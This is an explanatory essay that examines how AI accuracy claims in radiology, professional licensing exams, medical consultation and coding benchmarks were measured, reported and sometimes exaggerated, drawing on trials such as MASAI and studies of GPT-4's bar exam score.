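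"International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening" first compared the system with the decisions radiologists had made when the women were screened. In the American data, the system's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its false-negative rate was 9.4 points lower. In the British data, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points. In a second comparison, six American radiologists read 500 of the American cases, and the system's AUC was 0.115 higher than their average.

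This time the radiologists could consult patient histories and earlier mammograms, while the system saw only the latest images. But the six readers were taking a test in which no patient's health depended on their answers, and people may read scans differently in those conditions. The British comparison is also limited, because two radiologists read each mammogram in Britain and the differences of 1.2 and 2.7 points are relative to the first of them. McKinney and colleagues showed only that the system was not appreciably worse than the pair's joint decision.

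Google's announcement, Shetty and Tse's *Using AI to improve breast cancer screening* (2020), got this right. It said the model "surpassed individual experts" and called for more research, including clinical studies that follow patients forward in time. Eddy's *Google AI platform aids oncologists in breast cancer screenings* passed on that caution. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new AI detects breast cancer more accurately than doctors* (2020) quoted the phrase about individual experts but left "individual" out of its headline, even though British screening doesn't rely on individuals. It also reported the drop of 5.7 percentage points as "5.7% fewer false positives", which is a different quantity. KFF Health News' *Google AI System Proves As Good At Detecting Breast Cancer* was more restrained, adding "Sometimes" to its headline and pointing out that doctors had beaten the machine on some cases.

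The main scientific objection was that nobody outside Google could check the result. *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) complained that McKinney and colleagues had released neither their code nor their trained model. They had also left out several settings needed to rebuild the system, including the learning rate for two of its three networks. The paper argued that if privacy prevented the release of the scans, Google could at least have published the model's predictions alongside the correct labels, so that others could redo the statistics. It argued that the omissions turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

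McKinney and several co-authors replied in the same issue. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum and said researchers could apply for access to the British scans, which another group had already used. They refused to release the model. They wrote that regulators would probably class it as a medical device, so people might misuse an unapproved copy, and that it might leak information about the patients whose scans were used to train it. They also said medical technology has to be commercially sustainable. These are reasonable grounds for not giving everyone the model, but they don't explain why a few independent researchers couldn't have tested it under supervision, which Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested as a minimum for restricted data.

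The criticism was then somewhat exaggerated too. A VentureBeat headline said critics called Google's research "useless" without transparency. Haibe-Kains had said something close to that in an interview, but a result that outsiders can't reproduce may still be true, and the published comment credits the study with showing the "high potential" of AI for breast screening.

### Why a good reader of scans can be wrong most of the time

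Even a reproducible accuracy figure can mislead readers about how a system will perform in screening, because few of the people screened have the disease. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads scans from 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. It would be expected to flag 90 of those 100 people, along with 990 people who don't have the disease, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would have it.

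| | Half the scans show disease | 0.5% of the scans show disease |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct alarms (90% of those) | 4,500 | 45 |
| Scans without disease | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| False alarms (10% of those) | 500 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4,500 of 5,000, or 90% | 45 of 1,040, or about 4% |

The system is equally good in both columns. What changes is the number of healthy people who can set off a false alarm. If p is the share of scans with disease, the general formula is

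share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

When p is 0.5%, a system with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% for half of its alarms to be correct. In the second column, however, the system's negative results are very reliable, with only five errors among 8,960 cleared scans. A tool like this could be unreliable for telling women that they have cancer and still be good for deciding which scans need less attention.

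Researchers have a good reason to build test sets with far more disease than a clinic would see, since a random sample of 420 screening mammograms might contain only two or three cancers. The X-rays that CheXNeXt and its nine radiologists read included at least 50 cases of each finding, or 12% of the set. In the full collection, only about 1% of images carry the pneumonia label. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't automatically change with the amount of disease, which makes them convenient for such tests, but for the same reason a patient can't judge from them alone how worried to be about a positive result.

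### What happened at other hospitals

A model can also lose accuracy when it moves to a new hospital, for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Zech and colleagues studied this in a 2018 *PLOS Medicine* paper, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one or two of these institutions, then tested them on new X-rays from the same institutions and from outside ones. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on the outside hospital's X-rays. One network, trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

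Zech and colleagues found a likely cause. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, since hospitals use different equipment and place different markers on the film. Rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would have achieved an AUC of 0.861. A network can therefore get much of a high score by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help it detect pneumonia in X-rays from Indiana.

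Three systematic reviews from 2020 and 2021 suggest that CheXNet's weaknesses were typical of the field at the time. In the *BMJ* in 2020, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. Only nine were prospective, meaning they collected cases after the study began, and only six were in a real clinical setting. The median study used four experts for comparison, as CheXNet's did. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, yet 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians, and only 31 studies called for further prospective research. They found only two published randomised trials of deep learning in imaging.

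Freeman and colleagues, also in the *BMJ*, reviewed 12 studies of AI in breast screening in 2021, covering 131,822 women. In all five small studies, with 1,086 women in total, AI was more accurate than radiologists reading a test set in a laboratory. Three large studies, with 79,910 women in total, instead compared AI with the decisions radiologists made in actual screening. In those, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

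Most of the 36 systems were entries in one open competition, so the figure of 34 out of 36 mainly describes the average entrant. People often repeat it as evidence that AI couldn't read mammograms, but a hospital would buy one of the best systems, and the review has much less evidence about those. None of the 12 studies tested what happens when radiologists use AI in screening, which is what hospitals most want to know.

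The rushed work on COVID-19 had the worst record. Roberts and colleagues, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, found 2,212 papers from the first ten months of 2020 on using machine learning to diagnose the disease from chest scans or predict its course. They narrowed these to 62 that met basic standards of quality and documentation, and concluded that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. Some research groups had taken their COVID-19 scans from adults and their other pneumonia scans from a collection of images of young children, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. Most of the studies were hurried and used whatever public images were available, so the review doesn't rule out that a careful team with good data could have built something useful.

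### Eye screening in Thailand

When Google's researchers took a well-tested system into clinics, they found problems that better data wouldn't have solved. The system, which had matched specialists in earlier tests, checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that used it in 2018 and 2019, and presented their findings in 2020.

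Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that they couldn't darken properly. The developers had designed the system to reject poor images, and it rejected 393 of 1,838 (21%), including some that looked readable to the nurses. A patient whose image was rejected might have to travel to see a specialist on another day, even if there was nothing wrong. Slow internet connections caused further delays, since each image had to go to a server for analysis. An accuracy figure based on readable photographs would not have shown any of these difficulties.

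This study became a standard example of medical AI failing in the real world, but Beede and colleagues didn't measure whether the system's diagnoses were right. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues did so in a later study (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022) that followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the same images, and its specificity was about the same. The earlier clinics' problems with lighting, bandwidth and referral rules were serious but fixable.

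### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can improve the reading of scans comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). It randomly assigned women who attended routine screening to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The commercial software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

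*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection hadn't fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, with all the women included, the rates were 6.4 with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Radiologists went from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1.

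Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and a more sensitive programme may find more of those. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If AI support helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings.

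Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The group screened with AI support had 53,043 women and the group screened without it had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

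| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard reading. AI support narrowly passed that test. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. About 82 women had interval cancers with AI support, against 93 with standard reading, a difference that could easily be chance.

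Many accounts of the trial left this point out. ecancer published a release with the claim that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) likewise introduced the trial as having "achieved a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. The release also described women screened with AI as less likely to develop aggressive or advanced cancers between screenings. Gommers and colleagues did count fewer of these cancers in the AI group, including 38 larger tumours against 48, but they presented these counts as descriptive, not as a tested result.

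The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement over standard reading comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and a third from the drop in interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, part of the gain in sensitivity benefited no one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more hopeful, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That makes a real benefit likely, but the trial hasn't shown that fewer women die.

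Positive results were also more likely to be correct in MASAI than in the invented example, because specificity was high. Out of every 1,000 women screened, radiologists with AI support recalled about six with cancer and about 15 without it for further tests, so about 30% of the women recalled had cancer.

MASAI therefore supports a fairly strong claim about the job of screening. In a well-run programme, radiologists who used this software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, raised no more false alarms, and did little more than half the reading. Studies elsewhere also found benefits, although they weren't randomised. The European position paper cites two in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI on a national scale in Germany, where the screening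 programme requires two independent readers.

The trial did not test whether software can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group and there was no AI-only group. The software did replace the second reader for most women, which considerably reduced the reading workload.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to that question. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI acted as an independent reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. Since all three read every mammogram, Dembrower and colleagues could work out how many cancers each combination would have caught. In their 2023 results, two radiologists found 250 cancers among 55,581 women, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. This supports Hinton's claim about reading images, at least for mammograms.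 But the AI worked alone only in the first stage, and radiologists still discussed the mammograms it flagged and decided whether to recall each woman.

Later versions of the software may not change this picture much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from 2026, compared an older version of Transpara with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45%. Several competing products have almost the same AUC on Norwegian data, around 0.92 or 0.93, and the study raises the possibility that AI working alone has reached a plateau. Part of the reason may be that some interval cancers weren't visible, or didn't exist, at the time of the mammogram.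 Still, a program that flags 45% of the cancers that screening missed could clearly help, as long as radiologists can pick those out from its false alarms.

### Hinton's forecast ten years later

Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed, and hospitals are still short of radiologists. In the United States, diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke. Europe has similar shortages in 2026. Lund University's account of MASAI described breast radiologists as in short supply, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to keep up double reading.

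In 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together, much as they did in MASAI, with AI making the radiologists more efficient and accurate.

The shortage shows that his advice about training was bad, since a country that had followed it in 2016 would now have even fewer radiologists. It is much weaker evidence about how well AI reads scans. Populations are ageing and doctors order more scans every year, so demand for radiologists could grow even if software did a large part of the reading. Doctors might also order more scans if reading them became cheaper. Regulation and legal liability also keep a human in the process, however accurate the software is. Finding out whether a radiologist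 still needs to look at every mammogram would require a trial in which no radiologist looks at the scans that AI rates as lowest risk.

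## What does passing a professional exam say about professional work?

In 2023, AI companies began to report scores on the licensing exams for law and medicine. These scores are especially easy to inflate into claims of general capability. People who pass the exams usually go on to practise, so a reader may assume that a model with the same score could too.

### GPT-4 and the top 10%

American law graduates normally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400, with half the marks from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". The score was 298. A separate paper by the researchers who ran the simulation reported 297,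 which is enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024).

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the top 10% figure came from. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the figure. It most likely came from a footnote in a draft by Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam and looked up GPT-4's score in an unnamed percentile chart they described as generally available online. One such chart, from the Illinois exam of February 2019, puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

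Most people who take the exam in February, however, are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken it before. The median score is about 264 on the February chart and 282 in July. On a July chart, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

July candidates include some retakers too, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers. He assumed their scores followed a normal curve around the official average of 287.6, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, he then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

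A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it changes with the group even when the score stays the same. About 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and half of those, 31% of the total, scored below 270 and failed. Without the people who failed, the calculation is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
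| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The abstract of the re-evaluation puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed. That is the figure its conversion table gives for a score of 300.)

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez's view that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. That seems right, because a percentile chart from the February exam mostly compares GPT-4 with people who have already failed.

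The essay results would matter most to an employer, since much of a lawyer's work is writing, but they are the least certain. Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's essays themselves, without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown. To place the essays at the 15th percentile, Martínez assumed that nobody with an essay score below 135 passed the exam. Martínez admits this is implausible, because strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays.

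In Martínez's replication, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7%. With a better prompt that included worked examples, it got 79.5%, which would have put it at the 95th percentile of July candidates on that half of the exam. The re-evaluation corrects GPT-4's ranking but doesn't change the finding that it passed. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was very large by any of these comparisons.

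Passing the bar exam is very different from doing legal work. The exam covers general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024) grants that the bar exam, unlike most benchmarks, was at least designed to measure how well people solve legal problems, but adds that passing it once reveals little about how a model would handle a real legal problem.

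### A perfect score at MIT

The bar exam result had a sound score but a misleading percentile. Another widely shared result, published three months later, had an unsound score. For *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reported that GPT-4 achieved "a perfect solve rate" on a test set of 288 questions without images.

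GPT-4 answered the questions and graded its own answers from 0 to 5 against the official solutions. By this measure, it solved 90% at the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues then retried the remaining questions with other prompts. The total rose to 93% when they added three similar questions with their answers, 95% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, 97% when they had GPT-4 criticise its own work, and 100% when they told it to answer as various named experts. They stopped retrying a question once GPT-4 gave an answer full marks, and they describe passing the rest on "until achieving a perfect score".

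Letting a model retry the questions it got wrong raises its score, as it would a student's. Repeated attempts also make grading errors worse. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model that never finds the right answer still has a 41% chance of getting a question accepted within five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). Some of the grades GPT-4 gave itself look generous. In the wider dataset, it gave itself credit for 89% of the 147 items whose answers were supposed to be images, although it could only produce text.

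Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, saw the paper on Twitter as it spread and grew suspicious of the dataset within two hours. Wccftech (2023) lists their main findings. Ten questions were impossible to solve as written, so a perfect score pointed to an error. Some prompts gave away the solution because they included answered "similar" questions that were too close to the one being asked. The students and outside volunteers also regraded 96 of GPT-4's first attempts by hand and found about 58% correct, 32% incorrect, and the rest invalid or mostly correct. The check was partial and provisional, but it suggests that the 90% for first attempts was already much too high.

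On 24 June, nine days after the paper appeared, three MIT professors listed as co-authors issued a statement saying that their colleague Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems. They also wrote that "GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The paper was later withdrawn.

That was a fair reply to the headline, but the episode doesn't show that GPT-4 was bad at coursework. Getting more than half of a set of MIT questions right at the first attempt was impressive in 2023. EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) later reported that systems like GPT-4 could answer up to 85% of a Swiss university's assessment questions correctly, although "up to" leaves their average score unclear.

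### When patients use the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether medical exam performance carries over to helping people, in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. For each situation, they chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

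Three groups of participants each had help from a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are about two years older than the best ones available in late 2026.

When the models received the full descriptions and worked without a human user, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with chatbots, by a factor of 1.76. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

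Information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they interpreted the models' replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people hadn't told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and users were poor at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

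Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, covering the same medical conditions as the ten cases. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people did on it with the models' help. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict the results well either, since the simulated patients did better than the human participants and failed on different cases.

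This is strong evidence that these exam scores didn't measure how useful the models were to the public, but weaker evidence about how much harm or good chatbots do in ordinary life, because the participants were reading about an illness instead of experiencing one and may have taken less care over their answers. The comparison with the models alone may also be a little unfair, because the scoring gave credit for any relevant condition and didn't penalise wrong ones, which rewards long lists.

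### What an exam leaves out

A medical licensing exam can leave many skills untested because its candidates have spent years in training, much of it with patients. They can hold a conversation and usually notice when someone has left out something important. The examiners can therefore concentrate on knowledge, and a good score is a reasonable sign that a candidate is ready to practise. A language model can have the knowledge without the other skills, so the same score is weaker evidence of how it would do the work.

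Exams also reward memorization, which is easier for models than for people. Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took an open-book bar exam because it had absorbed so much text in training. Its results on other exams were uneven in a way that would be odd in a person. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 placed 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but no higher on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. On a high-school English literature exam, it placed somewhere between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

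A model that doesn't know the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage can't give good advice about one. Heaven's call in *Large language models aren't people* (2023) to stop testing models as if they were human therefore goes too far if it means ignoring exams altogether. The bigger problem is that exam questions start too late. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical models begin after somebody has already turned a patient's worries into a well-described case.

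Human exams can also understate a model's abilities. Doctors specialise because nobody can master all of medicine, and a licensing exam gives no extra credit for knowing the rare diseases in every specialty. A model might be more useful for that breadth of knowledge than for anything on the exam.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025, Microsoft announced a test meant to overcome some of these problems. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, wrote that multiple-choice exams "overstate the apparent competence of AI systems". *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the new test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to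 give a diagnosis. One language model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers, and another judges whether the diagnosis is right.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, while another looks for evidence against the top one. Using OpenAI's 2025 model o3, MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%.

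The doctors worked under unusual restrictions. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources and, according to the announcement, had no access to colleagues or textbooks. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, although there was no time limit. Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban searches, because the cases and their answers are published online. But the 20% therefore measures what generalists can do from memory on cases chosen for their difficulty, not how often doctors misdiagnose their patients.

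Every patient in the test also had something seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. That rate matters a great deal in primary care, for the same reason it does in breast screening.

King and Nori's claim that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors is true of a setting that got 79.9% of cases right at about $2,400 per case. The doctors' tests and visits cost an average of $2,963 per case. The setting that got 85.5% right cost $7,184, and the o3 model on its own cost $7,850, about 2.6 times as much as the doctors. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of 200 cases, where the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors'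 choices.

The announcement said that AI's clinical reasoning exceeds that of "any individual physician" in many respects, although the study had included no specialists. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called the system "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*. But the announcement also listed the restrictions on the doctors and said that the system needed testing in real clinics. The paper was more cautious, stating that the results don't yet establish that the system works in practice.

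Within those limits, the result was remarkable. MAI-DxO did at least as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones. Most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so contamination is unlikely to explain its success. The underlying models had also improved quickly. Without the panel, GPT-4o, one of the models in the British trial, got 49.3% of the cases right, and o3 got 78.6%.

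### Have newer models and better interfaces closed the gap?

Defenders of medical AI can reasonably reply that the British trial gave people older models in a plain chat window. Newer models know more, and developers can build tools that ask for missing information or step in only when needed. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether patients would benefit.

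There is good evidence that the models have improved. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4o at combining written information with medical images, though "not quite ready for independent clinical use". But this evidence also comes from benchmarks, and GPT-5 is no longer among the newest models.

Giving the tool to health workers instead of patients avoids some of the difficulties, because health workers know which symptoms to report. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had seen some improvements in care with an early AI assistant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's later work on a version called AI Consult, which was meant to intervene at important decisions without sending staff too many alerts.

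*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial of this kind of help, covering 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The 103 clinical officers, health workers trained to diagnose and treat patients, used the clinics' electronic records with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without.

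After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. There was no sign that the assistance was unsafe, and the trial's conclusion was that any benefit was probably modest. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement on this measure, and the results don't rule out a worthwhile benefit for the few patients at risk.

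Google has tried to fix the problem of missing information more directly, with a chatbot called AMIE that interviews patients before they see a doctor. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six of them. This is encouraging because licensing exams barely test a model's ability to take a history. But 98 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true rate of about 3% needing one, which would affect many patients in a national health service.

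The study took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how the same patients would have felt after an ordinary visit. But Google titled its announcement *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

AI can also help patients without questioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, describes a study in which patients given plain-language AI summaries before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better consultations. The patients didn't have to work out which symptoms to mention or choose between several diagnoses, the two steps at which the British participants lost most of the information the models could provide.

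These studies make it likely that well-designed tools have narrowed the gap, but they differ from the British trial in the people using the AI, the task and the measure of success. The most direct check would be to repeat that trial with current models and a new control group, because an ordinary web search now often returns an AI-written answer too.

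## What do coding benchmark scores measure?

Coding benchmarks can be graded automatically by running each program against a set of tests, without expert judges or a rubric. A program passes if it behaves correctly in every case tested. How much a pass shows about coding ability depends on which problems the benchmark contains and how well its tests distinguish working code from broken code.

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short Python exercises, each requiring a single function. Such exercises soon spread across the internet and into training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and a similar benchmark. They found that models' performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most similar to their training data and those least similar. A gap that large suggests that familiarity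 contributed to the scores, though common exercises may also be easier.

### AlphaCode and the "average programmer"

DeepMind built AlphaCode for harder problems, like those in programming contests, where contestants have a few hours to write short programs that solve algorithmic puzzles. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reports its results on ten simulated contests from the website Codeforces. AlphaCode writes a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, runs them on the examples in the problem statement, and discards those that fail. It then submits up to ten of the rest.

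On average, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% of contestants, slightly below the middle. The same results placed it in the top 28% of people who had entered a Codeforces contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect the figures differ because stronger competitors enter more often and so make up a larger share of any one contest. AlphaCode's percentile, like GPT-4's on the bar exam, depended on the comparison group.

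DeepMind's announcement put AlphaCode "at about the level of the median competitor", as quoted in Pell's *AI programming system competes with human coders*. *A short comment on AlphaCode* (Davis, 2022) notes a headline claiming that DeepMind had called it "as good as an average human programmer". DeepMind had made no such claim, and Li and colleagues had described contest entrants as "a self-selected subset of all programmers". When *Science* published the study later that year, it likened AlphaCode to a novice with a few months to a year of training, according to Gizmodo.

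Davis thought AlphaCode was astonishing but worried about its method. AlphaCode needed a million candidate programs per problem to solve 34% of problems whose solutions were about 20 lines long. If the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with program length, a 200-line program might need 10⁶⁰. Davis said only an experiment could settle the question. The concern was fair for systems that generate many whole programs in the hope that one works, but it would have been a poor forecast for AI programming in general, because later systems write code in steps, run it and correct their mistakes.

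### From puzzles to real bugs

Professional programmers usually work on existing code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a coding benchmark, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. From about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), they kept 2,294 that the projects' maintainers had accepted, that resolved an "issue" (a bug report or feature request), and that came with suitable tests. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and a typical fix changed about 33 of them.

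The best model in the original study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because the models couldn't read a whole project and saw only the files that a keyword search chose. At one of the length limits that Jimenez and colleagues tried, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. When they gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%, which was still very low. The original score was therefore a poor guide to what a model could do with better tools.

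In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version meant to leave out unfair tasks. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. AI companies soon began regularly including their scores on it in announcements.

One of its tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user had pointed out that a login function shouldn't query the database when nobody has supplied a username. The model receives the text of this issue and a copy of Django from just before the fix, but it can't see the tests or the human solution. It has to find the function and change the code using a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and edit files. The human solution added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

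The benchmark then applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so a pass should mean that the bug is gone. The second set passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and nobody reads the code.

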